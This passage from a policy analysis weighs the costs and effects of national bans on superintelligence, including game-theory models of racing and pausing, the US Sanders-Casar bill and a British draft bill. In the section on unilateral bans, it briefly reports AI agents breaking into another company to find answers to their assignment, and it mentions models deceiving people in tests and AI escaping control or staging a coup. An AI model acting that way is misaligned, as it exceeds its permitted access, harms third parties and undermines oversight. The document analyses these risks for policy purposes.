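A ban could therefore be popular even if it is costly for the country. Axios reports that opposition to data centres has brought Sanders together with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and takes the bill as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, acknowledges voters' anxiety about jobs and electricity bills in an opinion piece, but warns that slowing innovation would let China write the rules (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

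Sponsors can also expect to be accused of disloyalty. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* accuses Beijing of orchestrating a campaign against American data centres through Sanders. A politician has to answer such a charge even if it is baseless. The companies and regions that lose business will also know what the ban cost them, but nobody will be able to show that it prevented a catastrophe.

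A government's willingness to act is thus poor evidence that the national cost is low. The political cost matters more for predicting which country will go first, while the national cost matters more for judging whether it should.

### Does a country gain by banning superintelligence alone?

ControlAI thinks a ban on building superintelligence would serve the interests of the country that passes it. Leahy and Alfour expect an uncontrollable system to be able to stage a coup, so a country that refused to build one would protect its own government. But they call a domestic data-centre ban "unilateral disarmament" because the country would give up precursors to superintelligence, whose scientific and economic benefits also support military and diplomatic power.

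Staying out of the race probably doesn't protect a country much if others continue. A superintelligence that could kill everyone would be as dangerous to Americans if it came from China. The host does face some dangers first, such as a company using its AI to seize power from the government that regulates it, and a national ban would help against those. But AI agents can do damage at a distance. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise because they were looking for answers to their assignment. The company's location hardly mattered to that choice of target. A government therefore has a good reason not to host superintelligence, but the benefit is smaller than "protecting the host" suggests unless the ban also delays everyone else.

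The cost also depends on when the ban would take effect in practice. Nobody can recognise the last step before superintelligence, so a regulator who wants to be reasonably sure of acting in time has to act early.

Suppose a developer would reach superintelligence between 6 and 24 months from now, with every date in that range equally likely. A regulator who accepts a 5% risk of being too late has to stop the work just before month 7, and on average gives up eight months of progress on systems that are not superintelligence. A regulator who accepts a 50% risk can wait until month 15 and gives up only a little over two months on average, but few people would call a rule with that much risk a ban. Better ways of measuring how close a system is to superintelligence would narrow the range and reduce the progress lost.

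ControlAI's ban thus costs little mainly while it has no effect. Once it stops work early enough to be safe, it in effect restricts precursors, and the country starts to lose research, investment and perhaps military strength. The country could lose less than under a data-centre moratorium, because a law could stop the largest training runs and the automation of AI research while letting companies continue to sell existing models and build data centres to run them. A law that does not yet stop anything could still be useful if it set up the agency, the inspections and the protection for whistleblowers in advance.

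| What the law stops | Cost to the United States | Cost to a small state with no frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final step to superintelligence | Almost nothing until that step | Almost nothing |
| Frontier research, with a safety margin | Future systems, some investment, possibly its lead over China | Almost nothing, unless stronger states retaliate |
| New data centres | Much of the planned investment and part of its advantage in compute | Some foreign investment in cloud services |
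| Use of AI already on sale | Existing products and the productivity they bring | Much the same services, nearly all of them imported |

### What the United States has at stake

How much AI investment adds to American growth depends on how much the investment rises, not on its level. If AI spending rose by $250 billion in a year and equipment imports rose by $100 billion, AI investment would add about half a percentage point to growth. A law that held spending at its current level would remove that half point, but it would shrink the economy only if it made spending fall.

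Shares are a second source of exposure. Investors may sell as soon as they expect a ban, so part of the loss could come before the law passes. An analyst who compared only the share prices just before and just after the vote would miss that part.

A fall in share prices reduces output mainly by making shareholders spend less. If households cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar of wealth they lost, a $5 trillion fall would reduce spending by $150 billion a year, or about half a percent of output. Adding the whole $5 trillion to the cost would count the same loss twice, because share prices reflect expected future profits, which the estimate already includes under lost output and lost future systems.

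A ban could also endanger a developer's contracts for computing, even if it left current products alone, when the developer can pay for those contracts only by growing. The country would lose the value of half-finished buildings and specialised equipment that nobody else wanted, and would suffer further damage if lenders failed. It would not lose the full face value of the contracts, because money that the developer did not pay a supplier would still be in the country or with the developer's investors.

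On these rough assumptions, a ban that cancelled a third of the spending and caused a $5 trillion fall in shares would cost the United States around 1% of output in its first year. A financial crisis could make that several times worse. Even so, the near-term economic loss looks bearable for a country that believed its survival was at stake. The main dispute is over the systems it would never build and what China might do with similar systems, which can't be settled by estimating changes in investment or share prices.

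### What a small state would give up

New Zealand has about five million people, no frontier developer and no significant role in making advanced chips, so it would lose almost nothing at home by banning the development of superintelligence. It would need a few officials to check that no company was using the country's data centres for a forbidden training run.

The serious costs would come from abroad or from careless drafting. A ban on using any AI that matched people across many tasks could deprive businesses of tools they already rely on. It would also shut New Zealand out of future systems, even if other countries built them safely. A law that covered only development would avoid both problems.

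Retaliation is unlikely but could easily outweigh all the other costs. If AI services added 1% to New Zealand's output and a ban carried a 5% chance of losing them for two years, the expected cost would be 0.1% of a year's output, or roughly a quarter of a billion US dollars. When New Zealand refused entry to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the 1980s, the United States suspended its security guarantee but did not impose trade sanctions, and New Zealand kept the policy. The reaction to a ban on superintelligence would probably be milder, because the ban would take nothing from the United States, while the nuclear policy kept American warships out of New Zealand's ports.

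### How far the sacrifice is overstated

People who think a US ban would be very costly usually mean that China would gain from it. ITIF says the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" and give it a decisive lead without removing the underlying risks. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, published a commentary titled *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad* in September 2026. *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026), also from AEI, attributes calls for a permanent ban to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. That may explain why some people want a ban, but it is not evidence about what a ban would cost.

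AEI's scholars do not all draw the same conclusion. Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that if Washington is considering a slowdown, it also needs to get serious about making China slow down too.

Abiri replies that countries have accepted a false bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which they give up safety rules to win the race. He disputes all three claims the bargain depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

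He points out that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a public chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. A short lead is worth less, but a country that gives one up will also fall behind sooner. This evidence may not tell us much about superintelligence, and a ban matters most if superintelligence is achievable. Another Brookings article cites Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who argue that in that case rivals would find it hard to copy quickly.

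Abiri uses examples from other industries to argue that rules need not slow innovation. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. He admits that badly designed rules can be costly, citing US banking reforms that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses.

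These examples are good evidence for licensing and audits, but they provide very little evidence about a ban. Faster drug reviews help companies because the regulator eventually approves many of the drugs, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave nothing to approve. Abiri also cites Baidu, a Chinese technology company that had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. He uses the case to show that China regulates AI too, but it also suggests that regulation can set a country back, since six months is close to the whole American lead over China.

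Abiri is more persuasive on security. If rivals obtain the same capabilities a few months later, a country that raced without safeguards has gained a brief advantage and helped create a lasting danger. ITIF objects that a ban would rest on predictions about what AI might become, but its own warning of a decisive Chinese lead rests on the same kind of prediction. One can reasonably doubt both predictions, but it is harder to accept that AI will be powerful enough to decide the balance between states while dismissing the possibility that it will be powerful enough to escape control.

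How much China would gain also depends on what it wants. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that talk of a race misrepresents China's priorities, and notes that some of the people promoting it want government contracts or looser rules. But Leahy and Alfour point out that Alibaba openly pursues superintelligence. Chinese companies would not need a government crash programme to catch up with American developers who had stopped.

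The high estimate is therefore most convincing for a long American ban on frontier research that China does not match, if people can control what they build. Abiri's objections are strongest against the claim that any safety rule would make a country lose the race. Most proposals fall between these two cases, and their cost depends on how long they last and how much AI development they stop.

### A test for the countries in between

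A country can resolve the dilemma on its own only if its ban would have some direct effect and would cost it far less than a ban would cost the United States. New Zealand's ban would be cheap enough but would have no direct effect.

The comparison should assume the same type of law in each country and measure cost as a share of national output, since a loss that would be minor for the United States could ruin a smaller economy. The ban's effect should be measured after accounting for AI development that moves to other countries.

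Suppose a country's ban would delay superintelligence by an expected two weeks and cost 0.1% of its output a year. That country would pass the test and deserve a closer look. Another country might cut off something that frontier developers need and gain a two-month delay, but lose its main export industry and its military protection. It would fail the test, however useful its ban was to everyone else, unless other countries agreed to cover part of the loss.

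## Could the United States or China afford to go first?

Opponents of a US ban think it would be too risky while China keeps working toward superintelligence. Whether they are right depends partly on which outcome a government considers worse, a rival controlling superintelligence or nobody controlling it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a government that cares only about its own country would still stop. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban, but the assumptions are explicit and anyone can redo the mathematics.

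### When a leader would stop for its own sake

In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. A state that pauses takes every precaution and moves more slowly, but if it still wins, it does so safely.

Four quantities determine the choice:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's overall advantage in things like compute, research progress and GDP. Zero means the two states are level.
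- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) compares a catastrophe with a safe win. If C is 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as the win is good. Both states suffer it, whichever of them caused it.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) reflects doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, and whether anyone can. The higher it is, the less the gap decides who wins.

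A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. The 15% is a judgement based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38–51% of respondents put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more.

If the laggard races, the leader still does better by pausing when

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing state keeps control (0.85), and L is the leader's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. B = (1 − s) / σ represents the speed that racing adds. In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the terms before L multiply to about 19.7. If the states are level, L is 0.5 and the threshold is 8.9. If the leader is 0.1 ahead, L falls to 0.27 and the threshold to 4.3.

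Similar formulas give the value of C at which each state would pause in the other cases:

| Capability gap | Leader pauses although laggard races | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Laggard pauses although leader races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | Any value | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Any value | Any value | 17.8 | 3.9 |

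Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by their stable outcomes. When the states are level and C is below 1.6, both race whatever the other does (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would race otherwise (Trust). Above 8.9, both pause even without trust (Safe Harmony). In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This happens only when the leader is well ahead. With a gap of 0.2, it occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

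Subversion, where one state races while the other pauses, is the important case for a first mover because a first mover stops alone. Racing against a paused state adds 0.15 to the racer's capability. A leader that pauses with a 0.2 lead would still win 62% of the time. But racing raises the laggard's chance of winning to 38%, from 12% if both paused, so the laggard accepts the risk of catastrophe.

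The values invented earlier for controlled superintelligence and extinction (30 and 100 years of national income) make C about 3.3. If both governments had these values and the United States was 0.2 ahead, it would pause and China would race. With a lead of 0.1, the United States would pause only if it expected China to pause too. Nobody has converted this scale into months, so it is unclear which case is closer to the real American lead.

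Pausing is easier to justify when winning matters less or the result is harder to predict. At a gap of 0.1, the leader's threshold against a laggard that keeps racing falls from 4.3 to 2.7 if W is 0.7, or to 1.4 if uncertainty doubles.

### Why this does not justify a permanent ban

In the model, a state that pauses can still win, but a country that permanently banned superintelligence could not win while it kept the ban. If the leader is certain to lose by stopping while the laggard races, the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether or not the leader stops, because the model has only one winner and any racing winner brings the same risk. The leader would give up its chance of winning without reducing the risk, so racing is better for it however high C is.

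This conclusion would be weaker if a race between two countries were more dangerous than one country working alone, which seems plausible. But the result for a leader that pauses alone supports a pause by a country far enough ahead to finish safely afterwards, not a permanent US ban regardless of what China does.

The model also gives an odd result when racing becomes more dangerous. If the risk doubles to 30%, a leader that is 0.2 ahead becomes less willing to pause, and its threshold rises from 1.4 to 4.3. This happens because a single number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds, so raising the danger also gives the laggard a bigger boost. In reality, a country might learn that racing is more dangerous without learning that it adds more speed.

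In practice, the answer depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see it as worse. They cite a 2023 letter in which more than 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause, a declaration on AI risks by 28 countries later that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since. This is good evidence that governments take the risk seriously enough to study it, but much weaker evidence that any of them thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good.

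President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. In the model's terms, he seems to believe W is close to 1, which makes pausing harder to justify.

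### How long a leader can stand still

A leader that wants to pause and then finish needs to know how long it can pause before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that is six months behind when AI starts to automate machine learning engineering. From that point, the leader would need 18 months at full speed to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader halts instead, the rival takes 12 months rather than six to catch up.

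The laggard needs the extra time because much of its progress comes from the leader. Suppose it is six steps behind and takes one step a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from the leader's ideas. When the leader halts, the laggard continues its own research but has less and less left to copy. If copying closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each month, the laggard will still be nearly two steps behind after six months and will need about 12 months to catch up. A laggard that took a full step a month through its own research would need only six months.

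In this simple version, which leaves out the acceleration in Gan's full model, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of copied progress to own progress when the leader halts, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. With u = 4 and δ = 0.133, T is 12.1 months. In the full model, the laggard initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated the copied share, 81%, that would make them consistent. The 81% is therefore not a measurement, and the model does not independently confirm the 12 months. In the simple version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time would imply that 94% of the laggard's progress was copied, while an eight-month lead would imply 58%. If China depends less on American work than Gan assumes, the United States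 can stop for less time. With a six-month lead and a copied share of 41%, China would catch up in 7.6 months.

A leader could also slow down drastically instead of stopping. It would stay ahead as long as its research moved at least as fast as the laggard's own, which in Gan's scenario runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Since research speed rises only with the square root of compute, matching that pace would take less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with the 50% it normally uses for capability research. But its lead would shrink until it had almost no time to respond to a surprise.

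### Rules that slow the leader at the wrong time

Some ways of slowing down would make the world less safe if the rival kept racing. Gan estimates the global probability of catastrophe under several rules for the leader, with the laggard at full speed throughout:

| What the leader does | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If the laggard also carries on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
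| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Races, but moves compute from customers until safety has 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Slows down to keep monthly risk under a cap | 97% | 99% |
| Makes its researchers use older models | 87% | 97% |

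The risk cap lowers the risk from the leader's own development from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule lowers it to 68%, so both would look sensible to a government that ignored its rival. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, and a laggard that follows no such rule can then catch up. The laggard's contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the cap and to 36 under the older-models rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild, voluntary version of the older-models rule.

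How the leader uses its spare compute matters as much as how long it pauses. A year's pause leaves a 29% risk if the leader runs a large safety programme. If it does no dedicated safety research, the risk is 71% and the laggard overtakes it. Moving compute from customers to safety without slowing down would do better than pausing without safety research.

Most of the benefit of pausing depends on what happens after one country finishes. The lower estimates assume that the winner also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for example by defending against it. Without this assumption, a 12-month US pause would barely help, because China would go on to build equally dangerous systems. If China adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 94% with a full-speed race and 47% with the pause. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to publish its safety research,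 if it could do so without giving away capabilities as well.

These percentages describe a scenario that Gan chose, based partly on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and are not forecasts. The comparison between rules is more useful than the numbers, but even that could change with different assumptions about how quickly safety research works.

### A pause with an end date

The United States could pause for less time than its lead and restart before China overtook it. The lead would shrink fastest at the beginning, because China would have the most left to copy. In the six-step example, a three-month pause uses up about 40% of the gap, a six-month pause almost 70%, and a 12-month pause all of it. A three-month trial is therefore less cautious than legislators may think, because the first three months use up more of the lead than any later three.

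In return, the country gets time to do safety research, negotiate with China, and protect its models and methods from theft. Better protection can also lengthen the pause. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which the laggard copies the leader lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 and reduces the risk from 29% to 18%. A government that plans to pause should therefore improve security first.

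A pause delays the leader by less than the length of the pause. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, whether or not developers use it for capability research. By Gan's formulas, a leader that paused for 12 months at the start could then do the remaining 18 months of work in about 11 months, finishing only about five months later than if it had never paused. It would have an extra year of safety research, but would go through the most dangerous period faster.

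The United States would also keep most of its advantage in compute, so China could overtake it and still lose the race. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waits for 36 months falls behind a rival that keeps racing, but then restarts and finishes first, in month 39.6. The danger for the United States would be what China might do with a temporary lead. If a lead of a few months were enough to disable an opponent's defences, the American advantage in compute would offer little protection.

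A lead is also hard to rebuild, so it matters when the country uses it. Gan finds that if the leader would need 18 months to finish, it should pause as soon as AI automates machine learning engineering. If it would need 36 months, it should wait until about month 15, when a pause reduces the risk from 87% to 49%. A government would not know in advance which timeline it faced, which is a reason to tie the start of a pause to what AI can do instead of a calendar date.

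### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a permanent ban with an indefinite pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

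Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the threshold would cover every American frontier developer. If the pause worked and lasted long enough, the world might gain the four months to a little over a year estimated earlier for a complete American ban. It could gain much less if companies could research systems below the threshold and apply what they learned once the pause ended.

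The pause could easily outlast the American lead. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, took a year to open and another 18 months to issue its main mortgage rules. If the new department took as long, American developers would be idle for two and a half years, while a leader in Gan's scenario can safely pause for only 12 months. A deadline, or a clause allowing work to restart if China came close, would greatly reduce the strategic disadvantage but would also weaken the ban.

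The cost of the permanent ban depends on its definitions. According to Stan, the bill's text defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first part is harder to meet than the "match or exceed" standard in the sponsors' summary, which weakens the objection that the bill would outlaw products already on sale. But Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. Existing models can deceive people, at least in tests. Stan, however, describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would cost companies far less than a ban.

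The prison terms and the threat of dissolution would make the law hard to ignore at home. They would also force American competitors to stop together, which companies cannot arrange by themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their safeguards prove inadequate. Without the bill, a company that keeps such a promise loses business to its American competitors.

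The bill's pause would not apply to foreign competitors. The bill makes it US policy to seek agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department on this. But the domestic pause doesn't depend on these efforts succeeding. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Export controls would help a little. In Gan's scenario, halving the growth of the laggard's research capacity gives the leader another 1.3 months.

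The bill therefore fits poorly with the case in which a leader gains by pausing alone, because it could use up the whole lead without requiring anything of China. Its sponsors would answer that a country should not build something that could destroy it, whatever its rivals do. That is reasonable if American developers are as likely as Chinese ones to lose control, and if stopping the Americans makes a catastrophe less likely overall, though the second condition is harder to establish.

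Congress was unlikely to pass the bill in 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One obstacle is economic exposure. About 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### If China went first

A Chinese ban alone would not directly cause any delay, but it would remove the main American argument for racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of a racing rival will pause only if C is at least 4.3. If the rival has paused, C needs to be only 0.4. Many more governments would accept a value of 0.4 than 4.3.

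Suppose there is a 5% chance of a US ban if China continues, and a 20% chance if China stops. Using the earlier invented dates, a US ban alone causes a delay of six months and a joint ban causes a delay of 24. The expected delay is then 0.3 months without a Chinese ban and 4.8 months with one. China's ban would therefore add 4.5 months, or 2.9 if relocation speeds up development in other countries, although there is an 80% chance that it would achieve nothing. These probabilities are guesses, but the example shows that China would be a valuable first mover even if its ban only modestly raised the chance of a US ban.

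Some leaders in the American AI industry have more or less said that a Chinese ban would change their minds. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the next month that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A Chinese ban would largely meet both conditions and make it harder for either man to justify adding new ones.

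Other opponents have reasons that would still apply after a Chinese ban. ITIF would still object to losing the benefits of more capable AI. Anthropic also wants democracies to lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. A president who wants to win might see a Chinese ban as a chance to win easily, and Trump's promise to keep the American lead suggests that this is a real possibility.

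China would be taking a considerable gamble by going first. At a gap of 0.1, a laggard that expects the leader to keep racing regardless should pause only if C is at least 13.4. The threshold falls to 2.8 if it expects the leader to pause too. China would therefore want some assurance from the United States before acting, and with that assurance the two countries would be close to a joint ban.

The economic cost might be lower for China than for the United States. JPMorganChase describes an American strategy that concentrates on the most capable models and a Chinese one that increasingly emphasises rapid adoption, cheap "good enough" models and technology exports. A ban on frontier research would leave much of the Chinese strategy intact. It would hurt companies such as Alibaba that openly pursue superintelligence, and Chinese models would probably improve more slowly. The greater harm to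 China would be military, if American developers built superintelligence and kept control of it.

By the autumn of 2026, US and Chinese leaders were discussing AI, but Trump was still publicly committed to winning the AI race. He told the United Nations in September, the week of President Xi's state visit to Washington, that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders urged Trump to agree on limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

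The two governments had already agreed at a May summit in Beijing to begin talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that a leader's endorsement will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can test models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. So a pledge by Xi that China would never build superintelligence would be worth little to American officials if no Chinese agency could say which training runs the pledge ruled out.

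### What would make a Chinese ban credible

Bitcoin mining survived in China despite the 2021 ban, which shows why a Chinese announcement of a ban on superintelligence would not be enough to reassure American officials. They would worry about secret work by the state as well as by companies.

To be convincing, a ban would need to be something outsiders could check. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China pause, as Gan describes it, each side would declare its compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train only at audited sites. China could adopt some of this before any agreement, for example by publishing a limit on the size of training runs and inviting foreign inspectors to its largest data centres. Stopping a well-known programme, such as Alibaba's, would be persuasive because Americans could see China making a sacrifice.

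If the United States then stopped too, each country would still be tempted to restart in secret. Gan's agreement model estimates how long inspections could prevent this. Each country gains from a joint pause because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves the cost of racing, and each will pay for monitoring only up to the value of that gain. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to deter cheating, since a country that is caught ends up back in a costly race.

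The agreement becomes harder to sustain with time, even if neither side cheats. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. China would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. A shorter catch-up time gives the United States less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Both countries would therefore find the agreement worth continuing until month 18.9.

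That date depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would continue |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never start |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
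| Each country's compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

The main example also assumes that a race is less dangerous than in the rest of Gan's scenario. If a race carried the scenario's 80% risk of catastrophe, the United States would not restart even after catching China cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. About six months of safety research would reduce the risk enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement would then hold only from month 6.1 to 10.4. Under milder assumptions, in which a race carries a 28% risk, the countries have less to gain from stopping, and the agreement lasts until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to month 5.3.

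## Countries that host part of a frontier laboratory

DeepMind started in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and Google DeepMind still has its headquarters there. No other country outside the United States and China hosts as large a part of a frontier developer. A British ban, unlike one in New Zealand, would therefore stop some frontier work, and it would barely affect most of the British economy. Its impact would depend largely on how much of that work ended and how much moved to California.

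### Frontier work in Britain

According to press reports in 2025, Google DeepMind had about 2,000 staff in Britain, perhaps a third of its total. Some of them work on biology or weather forecasting and have little to do with frontier models. In 2023, OpenAI chose London for its first office outside the United States. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft also have AI staff there, although many of the people at these four companies' London offices work in sales, policy or product engineering.

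A British ban would mainly affect researchers, because Britain has a much smaller share of the world's compute than of its talent. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the country's most powerful public supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Epoch AI's estimates for China imply a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents, so Isambard-AI has about 0.03% of it. Private data centres add more, and in September 2025 Nvidia announced plans for up to 120,000 newer chips in Britain, which would equal 1–2% of that total. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself and has little need to train them in Britain.

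### What the bill would prohibit

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, dates from before the introduction, so the text Sobel introduced may differ in places.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage British security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime. No product on sale today obviously fits this definition, so the draft avoids the main objection to the American bill. But the definition would also cover a superintelligence that people could control, because it is based on what a system could do rather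 than what it is likely to do.

The precursor controls would have a much greater effect on existing companies. The draft lists four "precursor skills":

- hacking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring enough money to buy infrastructure or staff
- developing dangerous technologies such as weapons

A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Deliberately making a model better at such a skill would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If the developer did not intend the improvement, a court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored or unreasonably accepted that risk.

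That presumption would apply to almost every new frontier model. Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). A developer could protect itself by following government rules on filtering training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour, but nobody knows whether it could do so and still build a competitive general-purpose model.

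The draft also forbids work towards letting AI do AI research with substantial autonomy. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, designs and tests algorithms, and Google reported that it had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The legality of such work would depend on whether a person had approved the design or method before each important stage. The home secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

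The draft regulates compute more lightly. The largest providers would have to record who uses their chips, how many and for what purpose, but the draft would not cap training runs or prohibit new data centres. In practice, it would ban frontier research, with a safety margin. It would also apply precursor limits at home immediately, which Leahy and Alfour advise the United States not to do.

Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could lose up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent, that would have been around $40 billion in 2025 if a court convicted Alphabet itself and not a British subsidiary. A convicted developer would also forfeit its models, and the court would normally have to order them destroyed.

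However, the draft applies only to activities in the United Kingdom. An activity counts as taking place there if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work does. A London team designing a model that Google trains in Oregon would probably be covered, as would an executive in California who directs the team. If Google did the same work wholly in the United States, it would not break British law.

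The draft would require the government to seek a global ban with inspections and measures to induce other states to join. Ministers would have to convene an international meeting at least once every six months and report to Parliament each year on progress. These duties would make it harder for a later government to drop the effort, though no law can make other governments agree.

### How much time a British ban would gain

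Google could start preparing long before the law applied, because Parliament would debate the draft first and it would come into force three months after royal assent. The main obstacle to moving researchers is that many would not want to go. Those who did could probably be working in California within months, since the US visa for transfers within a company has no annual cap.

Suppose London does 30% of Google's frontier research. Half the researchers there move within six months of the ban, and the other half leave the field. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, work that would have taken Google 24 months takes about 26.6. These assumptions are invented, and they probably overstate the delay, because Google could hire replacements or have AI do more of the work.

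The ban would delay superintelligence by less time than it set Google back, because other American developers would continue their work. Assuming a one-in-three chance that Google is a month ahead, the expected delay is about ten days. Disruption at the other companies' London offices might add a few more days.

Britain could try to keep more of the work from moving abroad. Its National Security and Investment Act lets ministers review some transfers of AI companies and assets, and a stricter law could forbid the export of models and code. But ministers could not easily stop researchers from leaving with what they know, and trying to keep Google's property in Britain would greatly increase the risk of a dispute with the United States.

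A British ban would be worth more if the United States had already passed one, because London would then be an obvious place for American developers to move. In the earlier example, an American ban gains six months. If Google carried on in London and finished three months before China, a British ban would recover those three months. Given the 5% chance of a US ban used earlier, this adds four or five days to the expected delay from a British ban. It would add nothing if the American law also covered what American companies do abroad.

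### What Britain would risk

American companies pledged £31 billion of investment in Britain in September 2025, when the two governments signed a technology agreement. A peer quoted by Westminster Brief ranked Britain third in the world for AI investment. Neither figure measures the cost of a ban, since most of the money is for data centres that serve ordinary customers, and the draft would not restrict those centres. Companies might still cancel some projects if they expected stricter rules to follow.

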